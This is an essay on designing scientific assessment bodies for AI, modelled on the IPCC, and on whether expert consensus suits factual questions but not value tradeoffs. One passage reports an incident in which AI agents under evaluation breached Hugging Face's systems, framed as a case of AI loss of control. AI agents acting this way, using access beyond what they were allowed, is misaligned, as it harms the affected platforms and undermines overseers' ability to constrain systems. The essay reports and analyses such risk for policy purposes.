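# Scientific assessment bodies for AI: how to design them, and whether consensus works beyond factual questions

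## What a scientific assessment body does

A scientific assessment body gathers experts to judge what existing research shows and report it to decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has two such efforts: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Their readers are ministers, regulators and diplomats, who don't have time to read the thousands of studies of AI, many of which conflict, or to work out which are right.

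On jobs, for example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the lost ones, while others expect automation to cut employment and wages significantly. A minister could build a policy on any one of these claims, but first needs someone to say which of them researchers have established and which they still dispute. The UN panel described the same difficulty in a release summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that governments are making consequential decisions on "rapidly changing, often conflicting sources of evidence".

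The idea of an "IPCC for AI" led to these two bodies within about three years. Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, mandated the Safety Report in November 2023. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. In 2024 UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel. The same year, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis urged that policymakers take part in the panel's work, as they do in the IPCC's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews both steps. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, and its 40 experts first met on 3 March 2026. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and its first thematic brief on 21 September, announcing the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International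 Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

### Assessment and its neighbours

Most of what scholars know about assessment comes from environmental science. The National Research Council's *Analysis of Global Change Assessments* (2007) compares eight cases, from the ozone layer to the Arctic, to find out why some worked better than others. It defines assessments as collective, deliberative processes in which experts review, analyse and synthesise scientific knowledge in response to what users need to know. Because the process is deliberative, the experts debate what the literature shows and reach a judgement, rather than only listing or summarising studies.

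That separates assessment from original research. Assessors decide how much weight to give results that others have published, rather than producing new results themselves. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, rules out new primary research in its assessments but lets authors re-analyse existing data and models to address a specific question (IPBES, 2018).

Regulation is also separate from assessment. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, the oldest UN body of this kind, has evaluated sources of radiation and their effects since 1955, and has left safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that this separation protects experts from political pressure and so makes them more credible. That is plausible,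 but the committee's history doesn't prove it, because a stable UN budget and a narrow subject may also have contributed to its credibility.

Auditors look at a particular product or firm. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an audit of a model uses evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour to establish whether the model meets some requirement. The British and American AI institutes jointly ran tests of this sort on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An assessment body examines how informative such tests are in general, which an audit of one model cannot establish. Bengio and colleagues, for example, concluded that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

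Of the activities close to assessment, political negotiation is the hardest to keep separate from it. Negotiators can concede one clause to gain another, but assessors must not strengthen a finding about cyberattacks in return for weakening one about jobs. The usual safeguard is a rule that the body's work should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, meaning that it may describe options and their consequences but not recommend one. This rule is hardest to uphold where governments have a say over the wording, as they do in the IPCC's summaries.

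### From mandate to release

An assessment starts with a mandate, in which someone with authority requests the assessment and states whom it should serve. Later work can do little to make up for a bad mandate. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 had no clear mandate from its intended audience, the member countries of the Convention on Biological Diversity. They had little interest in its questions and largely ignored its findings. The National Research Council thought the most common weakness was a mandate too large for the budget.

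The body then chooses which questions to assess. At IPBES, governments and other interested parties submit requests, an expert panel ranks them by factors such as the scale of the potential impacts and the money and people required, and the plenary of member governments decides. This stage deserves more attention than it gets, because a body that looks only at risks will report only risks. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, although nobody had shown that those problems had gone away. The team judged that its analysis would be most valuable where uncertainty was highest, and that the UN panel could take up the broader concerns.

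Governments and observers commonly nominate experts, and a smaller scientific committee chooses among them, as at IPBES. The committee usually has to consider the balance of disciplines and regions as well as talent. Nominees it turns down can still contribute. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, scientists nominated by governments but not chosen by the panel may register as reviewers.

The authors then read the literature and write a draft. Much of the skill is in stating how sure they are. IPCC authors do this with calibrated language, a fixed vocabulary for certainty. They choose terms based on the evidence available and how far the literature agrees. They need both because three small studies can agree perfectly and still support only a tentative statement.

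Review follows, often in rounds. Specialists outside the author team comment first, and governments, companies or civil society groups may follow. Assessment bodies differ in what they require authors to do with comments. The IPCC assigns editors to each chapter to make sure that authors take every comment into account, and it publishes the comments and replies together. The Safety Report's writers consider the feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

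The body needs a decision rule to end arguments and settle the text. In the IPBES plenary, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line but only "accept" the long technical chapters. The chair of the Safety Report has ultimate responsibility for the whole document.

The last stage is releasing the report, and poor timing can make even a good report less useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts an IPCC cycle at six to seven years, while the UN's AI panel has to report annually. The long cycle allows extensive review of drafts, but AI changes so quickly that a report produced on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

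### Consensus and the alternatives

People use "consensus" for two things. One is agreement in a field, where nearly all specialists accept a claim after enough replication and after different methods have converged. The other is agreement in a meeting, where all or nearly all the members of a body accept a sentence. Assessors hope that agreement in the meeting reflects agreement in the field, but badly chosen members can agree on something that the field disputes.

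Consensus in the second sense differs from other ways of settling a text. Suppose, for example, that ten economists estimate the chance that AI will reduce total employment by more than 5 per cent within a decade. Six say 10 per cent and four say 70 per cent.

| Method | What the body reports | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Unlikely", by six to four | The minority's reasons, and perhaps its existence |
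| Average of opinions | 34 per cent | The split; none of the ten believes 34 per cent |
| Chair's judgement | Whatever the chair thinks fair, perhaps "probably not, but a serious minority disagrees" | Any assurance that the members would sign it |
| Consensus | "At least 10 per cent", or "economists disagree, for these reasons" | A single answer to the question |

The first consensus sentence in the table fits everyone's opinion but is close to useless. The second is much better, and is roughly what Bengio and colleagues wrote about jobs when they described the disagreement and what each side expected. Experts who cannot agree on an answer can still agree on how to describe their disagreement, so consensus works on more questions than its critics sometimes allow.

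The main benefit of consensus is that it protects a finding from its opponents. They look for experts who dissent, and if every member has accepted the text, they will find none inside the body. But strict unanimity gives each member a veto, and the easiest way to satisfy a hold-out is to weaken the sentence. A two-thirds rule or a chair's discretion removes that veto, but critics can then complain that some members never agreed to the text.

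When a document collects only points of agreement, readers also cannot tell whether researchers disputed a missing topic or never discussed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has this limitation, though its attempt to summarise where AI researchers across the world agree is useful for governments planning research budgets.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

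The criteria usually used to judge assessment bodies come from research on why officials use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Cash, Clark and colleagues studied cases that included water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) argues that information influences decisions only if it is credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Information is credible if users think it meets scientific and technical standards. It is salient if it is relevant to a choice that users actually face and arrives in time for that choice. It is legitimate if users think the process was fair and took account of their concerns. The argument also appeared in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

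All three are perceptions, so the US Congress and a farmer in Zimbabwe may judge the same report differently. Few users can check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Failing one test can be enough to make a report ineffective, even if it passes the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on relevance. The early IPCC had trouble with legitimacy when participants from developing countries began to ask why it included so few of their scientists and perspectives.

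A measure that helps an assessment body on one test often hurts it on another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will be more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that the officials shaped the answers too. The US Climate Change Science Program met this suspicion because its reports needed the approval of senior government officials. The National Research Council recorded the scepticism, which arose even though the programme posted the versions from before and after review so that anyone could trace the changes. Keeping officials out protects credibility but brings back the biodiversity problem, in which scientists answer the questions that interest them. Broad participation raises legitimacy, but it costs money and can make the science look political.

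Sometimes one measure helps with all three. Adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment that rich countries dominate can bring in missing knowledge and better questions, and gives more people a stake in the result. Cash and colleagues describe a similar success in south-west Nebraska. Farmers and state managers chose the questions for a model of the aquifer under their land, such as how capping pumping would affect depletion. Government and university scientists did the modelling, subject to peer review, and a local water manager and an agricultural adviser carried messages between the two groups.

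The evidence for the framework consists only of case studies. *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on crisis communication, counts more than 30 behind the 2003 paper, and the cases named in the 2002 version concern farming, water, weather and fish. The National Academies committee adopted the three tests partly because nobody can cleanly separate an assessment's effect on a decision from other influences. The tests are good for explaining failures afterwards, but they do not show a designer how much credibility to give up for a given gain in legitimacy, and Cash and colleagues admitted that they had found no formula.

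### Facts, values and the evidence dilemma

A factual question is about what is true, or what would follow from a choice, and evidence could in principle answer it. "Has AI reduced the hiring of junior writers?" is factual. So is "Will AI reduce total employment by 2035?", even though no one can answer it yet. A value question is about what matters and how much, such as "How much lost work among young writers is acceptable in exchange for cheaper services?" Better employment statistics will make that question more precise but won't settle it. It also describes a tradeoff, a choice in which more of one valued thing means less of another. The argument that consensus suits facts but not tradeoffs depends on this distinction between factual and value questions.

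The case of genetically modified crops gives the argument some support. Velasco and colleagues recount how decades of studies led scientists to conclude that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones. The public dispute continued, but it is now often about ethics, economics and governance, where toxicologists have no special authority.

A conditional finding connects the two kinds of question by stating what consequences are expected if a policy is chosen. The Nebraska model produced such findings. The scientists could say how a cap on pumping would affect the aquifer without saying whether farmers should accept one.

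With AI, the evidence for such findings tends to arrive late. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early, on thin evidence, may entrench measures that do not work, but those that wait for firm evidence may act too late. In their February 2026 report, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of "loss of control", meaning AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published a brief on an incident from the summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel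 defined loss of control more loosely, as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and it did not predict a severe case, so the two documents do not directly contradict each other. Still, a minister who had treated the February judgement as settled would have had to reconsider it seven months later.

Some developers had already faced the dilemma. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, though their tests had not shown that the models would. They released the models with additional safeguards. An assessment body can report what such tests found, how uncertain the results are and what the safeguards cost. But how much doubt to tolerate before acting also depends on how bad it would be to act needlessly or to fail to act on a real danger, and people who accept the same evidence can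 disagree about that.

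## The argument that consensus suits facts but not tradeoffs

If people who accept the same evidence can still disagree about what to do, there may be questions that an assessment body should not try to settle by consensus. A common view is that experts should agree on the facts where they can, and leave tradeoffs, such as progress against disruption, to politics. Set out in full, the argument runs:

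1. Agreement among experts deserves trust when evidence produced it, so that other competent people who studied the same evidence would probably reach the same answer.
2. On a factual question, evidence can in principle produce such agreement.
3. On a value question it cannot, because people can accept every finding and still care about different things.
4. Every tradeoff contains a value question.
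5. So if experts agree on a tradeoff, something besides evidence must have produced their agreement. They may have similar backgrounds, or they may have bargained, or chosen words vague enough for everyone.
6. Consensus among experts therefore suits factual questions and does not suit tradeoffs.

Writers on AI tend to assume parts of this argument rather than argue for the whole. Pouget and Dennis (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, say that managing those risks will take coordination among actors with different interests and values. They call a shared, science-based picture of reality an important first step, which implies that later steps need something else. An article in Foreign Policy reports that some observers blame differing interests and national values for the lack of substantial international action on AI. *NeurIPS should lead scientific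 consensus on AI policy* (2025) takes the opposing view, proposing that a leading AI research conference form a consensus on policy, modeled on the IPCC. Almost any policy involves tradeoffs, so if the argument is right, the proposal is too ambitious.

### Where the argument comes from

The premises are older than the debate about AI. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science*, named a class of questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". His main example was the effect of low doses of radiation, a factual question that no practical experiment could settle. Experiments on mice at high doses suggested that, if the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators then accepted, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Detecting so small an effect directly, at 95 per cent confidence,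 would take about 8 billion mice.

Weinberg thought a question could be "trans-scientific" because the research would cost too much, because the subject was too variable (as when predicting what one person will do), or because it was about what is valuable rather than what is true. A letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that this definition mixes questions science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. An AI panel should therefore not hand politicians a question such as employment in 2035, as if it were a matter of taste, merely because nobody can answer it yet.

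Weinberg also did not want consensus for every factual question. In the case of the supersonic airliner, he thought experts could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, while politicians had to decide whether to build the aircraft. The evidence on how its exhaust would affect the ozone layer was thinner. For that question, he suggested a hearing in which opposing experts argue before a board, because cross-examination forces them to admit the limits of their knowledge.

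The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. emphasized whether people share an aim. Pannell Discussions' *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007) retells two contrasting examples from his book *The Honest Broker*. In the first, people with a tornado approaching can stay in a fairly safe basement or travel to a completely safe shelter, but the storm could kill them if it catches them on the road. They all want to survive, so a good forecast of the tornado's path is nearly enough for them to decide. In the second, a community deciding whether to allow abortion has no such shared aim, and each side will use any new finding to defend the position it already held.

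The tornado decision is a tradeoff too, between a safer destination and a more dangerous journey. Experts can help so much because everyone weighs the two in the same way. Pielke adds a second condition in a column reprinted in *Pielke's Perspective* (2015). Experts who keep to the facts are most useful when values are broadly shared and the uncertainty is manageable. When either condition fails, he would rather they advocate a policy openly or act as "honest brokers" who set out the range of options. The argument should therefore say that tradeoffs cause trouble for consensus when the people concerned have conflicting values. Hardly anyone wants AI to help terrorists make a virus, so the question of which safeguard works best is close to tornado politics. People's values conflict more over how quickly to let AI replace translators.

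Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, goes further, arguing that research can prolong a dispute. Nature is complex enough for each discipline to produce its own sound findings, and each side can then pick the ones that suit it. He calls this an "excess of objectivity". In 2001, for example, two ecologists reported that genes from engineered maize had entered native Mexican varieties. Wayne Parrott, who engineers crops, said the paper's methods made it worthless. Allison Snow, who studies how genes spread between cultivated and wild plants, also saw flaws but thought half of the paper was well supported. Their disciplines had taught them to look for different things, so they could disagree without either being dishonest.

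Sarewitz concludes that politics should first bring the conflict of values into the open and settle it, and that research can then serve the agreed goals. His example is the US presidential election of 2000, when the Supreme Court ended the dispute over Florida within 36 days and most people accepted the new president although nobody had agreed on the count. He doubts that a team of experts on ballots and voting machines would have done as well. But most of his evidence comes from controversies that dragged on, so it cannot show how often research prevents one. Governments also fund more research on disputes that are already bitter, which would make research and deadlock appear together even if neither caused the other.

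### A worked example

Suppose a government could delay the deployment of an AI system by two years, and that the delay would cost $200 billion in output and spare 2 million workers a lasting loss, such as a career that never recovers. That is $100,000 for each worker spared. A finance minister who values preventing each loss at $60,000 would deploy now, while a labour minister who values it at $150,000 would wait. They agree on every fact, so a better study of the same facts would not resolve their disagreement.

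A different number of workers would.

| Workers spared by the delay | Cost per worker spared | Finance minister ($60,000) | Labour minister ($150,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $200,000 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 2 million | $100,000 | Goes ahead | Waits |
| 5 million | $40,000 | Waits | Waits |

The ministers disagree only if the number lies between about 1.3 million ($200 billion divided by $150,000) and 3.3 million ($200 billion divided by $60,000). Outside that range, the facts are enough to decide the tradeoff. The fourth premise is true because the value question remains, but the answer does not always depend on it. An assessment body that narrowed its estimate from "1 to 5 million" to "about 1 million" would have ended the ministers' dispute without discussing values. If it had narrowed the estimate to "about 2 million", it would have shown them that they disagree about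 something other than the data.

Now suppose the government asks a panel for a consensus on whether to delay. Its two members hold the same values as the two ministers, and they split the difference at $105,000. That is just above the cost per worker, so the panel recommends delay. If a third member joins who agrees with the finance minister, the average falls to $90,000 and the panel recommends going ahead. The change in membership reverses the recommendation even though the evidence is the same. This is the danger in the fifth premise, and readers of the recommendation couldn't detect it.

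Facts can change the ministers' minds in this example partly because both accept money as the measure. People who refuse to put a price on a ruined career, or who care more about who loses than about how many lose, may not change their minds at any number in the table.

### Values inside the facts

The argument works only if factual questions are mostly free of values, and philosophers have disputed that for decades. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that since evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, scientists have to decide how much is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas later argued that this problem, known as inductive risk, affects choices throughout research, such as how to classify ambiguous data. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin and disagreed about which showed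 tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours will produce more false alarms, but not counting them will miss more cancers.

Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model would help novices make a biological weapon. If missing a real danger is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the panel should warn whenever the chance is above 10 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it should warn only above 50 per cent. Two panels with the same evidence could therefore publish opposite conclusions.

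Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. The panel can report "30 per cent" and leave each minister to apply her own threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 30 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 per cent, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. In 2013 Gregor Betz proposed hedging the statement until it is beyond reasonable doubt. "Between 10 and 50 per cent" is safer than "30 per cent", and ministers with either threshold could still act on it. "Between 5 and 60 per cent" is safer still, but neither minister would know what to do with it. Betz's reply works in principle, but each time an assessor relies on it, the assessment becomes somewhat less useful to the reader.

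Hedging also doesn't remove the values built into word choice. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, list "efficiency", "vulnerability", "risk" and "development" among the terms that both describe and judge. "Artificial intelligence" may be another. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the definition agreed by the panel's 40 experts avoids mentioning the people who develop and train the systems, and fears that policies based on it will neglect their responsibility. The damage may be smaller, because the panel's report also says, as Salvaggio acknowledges, that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. But the experts could not have settled by measurement whether a definition of AI should mention developers. They made a choice, and a reader who sees only the agreed definition may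 mistake it for a finding.

Choosing which material to include raises a similar problem. Elabbar (2023), in *The curatorial view of assessment and the ethics of scientific advice*, treats assessment as a kind of curation and argues that its ethics should cover justice in how knowledge is distributed, as well as the decision-maker's freedom to choose. By that standard, a panel could state the uncertainty in its findings properly and still do badly if it answered only the richest governments' questions.

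Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on “How science makes environmental controversies worse”*, raised the problem of separating facts from values with defenders of the argument. Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, answered that their own papers had already denied a clean separation, and that admitting this does little to help find practical alternatives. That seems right. The boundary between facts and values is blurred, but most questions still fall mainly on one side of it. For example, counting the workers who would lose their careers involves some judgement about what a lost career is, but an economist can do it without deciding what each career is worth.

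### Mapping a tradeoff without choosing

Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that experts should not make the final choice, but argue that experts should still address tradeoffs, because people cannot judge a goal until they know what pursuing it involves. Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist, co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, so this is partly a practitioner's view. In their hypothetical case, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. The cheapest route uses a lot of bioenergy, but growing the crops takes land, which could raise food prices and even increase emissions. The government then has to add food security to its goals, and it may reconsider the 2°C target itself.

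They therefore want experts to be mapmakers, who describe several routes and the consequences of each, while policymakers navigate. Experts would seek consensus at most on whether their descriptions of each route are consistent and scientifically sound. Only policymakers would negotiate a political consensus.

Besides clarifying a disagreement, a map can identify an option that both sides prefer. Suppose, in the invented example, that experts find a third option: the government deploys the system now and spends $80 billion on retraining, which saves 1.5 million of the 2 million careers. The finance minister values the remaining 500,000 losses at $30 billion, for a total cost of $110 billion. She prefers that to deploying without the fund ($120 billion) or waiting ($200 billion). The labour minister puts the total at $155 billion, compared with $300 billion for deploying without the fund and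 $200 billion for waiting. Both ministers choose the fund, although they still disagree about what a career is worth.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch hope for overlaps of this kind, and Pielke thinks they have happened. He says substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, helped break a stalemate that more argument about the existing options would not have broken. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends something similar for AI policy, called "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons.

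Sarewitz had doubted this approach before Edenhofer and Kowarsch proposed their version. Scenarios of the future come from models whose builders and users have their own values, and a clear picture of who will lose may make a conflict worse. Who picks the routes also matters. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", and want policymakers and other stakeholders to share in the selection. They admit that many governments would rather not have their policies examined at all, as the IPCC found in 2014 when governments fought over the summary of its work on emissions.

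These doubts concern whether governments will tolerate a map of the policy options. The sixth premise still fails as worded, because experts who agree on the downsides of each option have reached a useful consensus about a tradeoff. The argument therefore needs a narrower conclusion, that consensus among experts does not suit the final weighing of the options.

### Agreement that hides disagreement

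A different criticism is that consensus can mislead even on factual questions. The philosopher John Beatty argued in 2006 that experts who present a consensus may conceal disagreements the public would want to know about. In 2007, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made a related complaint about the IPCC's new projections of sea-level rise, which left out a possible acceleration in ice-sheet flow because scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. Readers who looked only at the numbers would have thought the range of possible outcomes was narrower than it was.

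Assessment bodies can be strongly tempted to hide disagreement. According to *Scientific Consensus-Seeking*, a chapter on the IPCC, people think the panel's authority rests on communicating a scientific consensus, so admitting a split can look like giving up authority. Sarewitz, who sat on a National Research Council panel on climate feedbacks between 2001 and 2003, recalls that its draft warned there was "no guarantee" that more research would soon reduce the uncertainty in climate projections. Reviewers objected, and the panel learned that the report would not be published unless that language was removed. The panel cut the whole discussion, and the word "uncertainties" disappeared from the title. This is one member's account, though he supports it with quotations from the draft and internal memos.

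His other case shows how a narrow group can agree on something doubtful. The US Department of Energy wanted to store nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and needed to know how fast water moved through the rock. For over a decade its researchers put the rate at between 0.1 and 1 millimetre a year, low enough to meet the safety standard. Then outside reviewers pushed the department to drill a tunnel. Water in the rock contained traces of atmospheric bomb tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then gave a range of 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Later attempts to repeat the water analysis gave inconsistent results, so the true rate stayed uncertain, but the earlier agreement had been too confident.

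Pielke concludes that agreement is a social process and a poor substitute for truth. An investigation found that, on one US drug advisory committee, whether members had taken money from drug companies predicted their views on a drug's safety.

All this counts heavily against bodies that insist on a single answer or recruit from a single circle. It counts less against consensus itself, because members can agree on a description of their disagreement, and a body can bring in outsiders before it publishes. Pouget, Dennis and their many co-authors simply warned readers that authorship did not imply agreement with every point. The Yucca Mountain case gives the original argument some support, because digging a tunnel could show that experts had been too sure about water, but no physical discovery could show that $60,000 was the wrong value for a lost career.

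### Would an IPCC for AI politicise the facts?

The argument assumes that a body which keeps to the facts will be fairly safe from politics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, disputes this in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published after the Bletchley summit. It repeats three charges against the IPCC: that its reports are too pessimistic, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with ideological allies. It expected an AI panel to repeat these faults, and warned that the panel might end up approving models before release. The two bodies that governments later created only write reports, so that last fear has not come true.

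There is better evidence that governments influence the content of assessments. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* argues that states at the IPCC contest interpretations of the science in ways that would strengthen their position in climate negotiations. If so, the reports are both political agreements and summaries of the science. The pressure on a sentence then depends on how much it would harm someone's interests, and a factual sentence can do as much harm as any other.

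Sarewitz suspects that the stakes affect scientists' judgments too. In 1985 American seismologists gave a 95 per cent probability that an earthquake would strike near Parkfield, in a thinly populated part of California, by 1993, but the earthquake had not come by the end of 2003. He thinks they would have been less certain, and less united, about an earthquake in San Francisco. This is speculation, but it fits his observation that estimates at Yucca Mountain varied more once more people had a stake in them.

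Pielke has since joined the critics. In *The Political Agenda of the IPCC*, he objects to passages on "degrowth" and on "inner transitions", in which people come to reject carbon-intensive ways of life. Because these passages are about how societies might change, they are evidence that values enter assessments of solutions, but not that politics has distorted temperature measurements.

Defenders of government involvement reply that excluding governments would be worse. *The Science of AI Is Too Important*, an article by Hadrien Pouget, argues that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance", and the neglected biodiversity assessment of 1995 is an example. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and will lose its authority if it fails to balance them. On this view, some government interference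 is worth tolerating. Whether it is depends on whether governments can only comment on the text or can also delete from it.

Asking for the facts first can also be a political move, since a government that gains from delay has good reason to praise factual consensus. Green European Journal's *Why the IPCC Can't Escape Climate Politics* recounts that when the IPCC was founded, scientists thought they had enough evidence for a climate convention. The United States opposed one and proposed that everyone first agree on "the facts".

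### What the cases should show

Each of these positions implies something about how real assessments turn out.

| Position | What the cases should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus suits facts, not tradeoffs | Bodies agree on causes and effects, then stall or turn vague over who should bear the costs | People who start with different values reach a clear and lasting agreement on how to weigh them |
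| Facts carry values (Rudner, Douglas) | Members fight over thresholds and definitions in factual chapters, according to which error they fear | Members with opposed values readily sign the same probabilities |
| Experts can map tradeoffs (Edenhofer and Kowarsch) | Bodies agree on options and consequences as long as they recommend none | Governments or authors reject the map itself |
| Consensus hides disagreement (Beatty, Oppenheimer) | Agreed ranges are narrower than the experts' separate estimates | The two match |
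| Politics follows the stakes (Competitive Enterprise Institute) | Governments put pressure on any costly finding, including physical measurements | Governments accept costly physical findings and fight only over burdens |

Some outcomes fit more than one row. If governments deadlock over who should pay for cutting emissions, their values may conflict, or they may just want to avoid paying. A factual finding that threatens someone's financial interests is a better test. The finding that CFCs destroy ozone threatened the companies that made them but involved no dispute about values. If consensus held in that case, high stakes alone do not prevent consensus, although Sarewitz would add that the same companies soon had substitutes to sell.

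## The climate panel: one procedure for physical science and for burden-sharing

At the IPCC, the same governments use the same rules to approve statements about the atmosphere and statements about who emits and who should pay, so the two can be compared within one institution. If consensus suits facts but not tradeoffs, the approved text should be clear on physical science and vague or silent on burden-sharing. This has roughly been the pattern since 1990, although governments have also fought over physical findings that threatened their interests.

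### How the panel makes a report

The IPCC's members are 195 governments, whose delegates meet in a plenary. The plenary elects a chair and a bureau, mostly of scientists, to run each cycle of reports. Three working groups of authors do the writing. Working Group I covers physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, meaning ways of cutting emissions. A Synthesis Report then draws their work together. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) set out these steps:

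1. A scoping meeting of experts and users drafts an outline. The plenary decides whether to go ahead, and agrees the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments, observer organisations and the bureau nominate authors. The bureau members responsible for each working group choose among them, looking for a spread of views, regions and experience as well as a balance of men and women.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from published literature. They have to identify competing views that have significant scientific support.
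4. Outside experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and governments join them in commenting on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors. A guide from the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) lists among their duties making sure that genuine controversies appear in the text.
5. A smaller team, usually about fifty people, writes the summary for policymakers. Governments send written comments, then meet the authors to approve it.

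Governments only "accept" the long chapters, which remain the authors' responsibility. They "approve" the summary line by line, and most of the conflict occurs there. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) describes these sessions, drawing on more than 200 interviews and attendance at twelve authors' meetings during the sixth cycle. Staff project the summary on a large screen, and delegates can comment on every sentence, footnote and figure. A sentence under discussion appears in yellow and turns green once the plenary approves it. Hard cases go to smaller contact groups, and delegates often reach the last compromises in huddles late at night. Any government may speak as often as it likes, and all must agree, though in practice about forty take an active part.

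The authors have some power too. They "hold the pen", as participants often remind each other, and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support. Delegates cannot add information that the chapters lack. These limits help keep false sentences out, but they do not stop a single government from blocking a true one, so unresolved disputes tend to end in omissions. Tiredness also affects what gets accepted, and one author told O'Reilly and colleagues that "at 4 am you just say yes".

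The summary can also affect the chapters. After governments accept a chapter, its authors may still change it to make it consistent with the summary, provided they list the changes in writing.

### Words for certainty

The IPCC's calibrated language has two scales. Confidence reflects evidence and agreement and has five levels, from very low to very high. Likelihood expresses a probability for findings where authors can estimate one.

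| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

This is close to what Richard Jeffrey recommended in 1956, since the authors report a probability and leave readers to decide how much risk to tolerate. The scales also make agreement easier, because a delegate who doubts a finding may still accept it at "medium confidence". For the same reason, delegates can bargain over the confidence levels, and O'Reilly and colleagues list attempts to weaken them among the tactics that governments use.

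### The finding on human influence

The IPCC's best-known finding grew stronger with almost every report.

| Year | Agreed finding |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect is not likely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" on climate |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
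| 2007 | They very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century |
| 2013 | Human influence is extremely likely to have been the dominant cause |
| 2021 | It is unequivocal that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land |

These changes reflected new evidence. Temperature records grew longer, and researchers learned to compare the pattern of warming with the patterns that different causes would produce. For example, a brighter sun should warm the whole atmosphere, but observations showed the lower atmosphere warming and the stratosphere cooling, which is the pattern expected from greenhouse gases.

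At the 1995 approval session in Madrid, delegates from two oil exporters, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, still tried to weaken the conclusion, and the meeting argued at length over the adjective before settling on "discernible". Political pressure thus affected the wording of a physical finding that could cost governments money. It delayed and softened some sentences, but it did not stop the finding from growing stronger. Delegates who object have to argue from the chapters, which gave them less support with each report.

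The evidence would have improved without the IPCC, so the panel cannot take credit for the whole trend. Its procedure added the agreement of governments that had reasons to object. O'Reilly and colleagues write that few countries at the UN climate negotiations now openly question whether climate change is real, though countries disagree about which parts of the assessments matter most.

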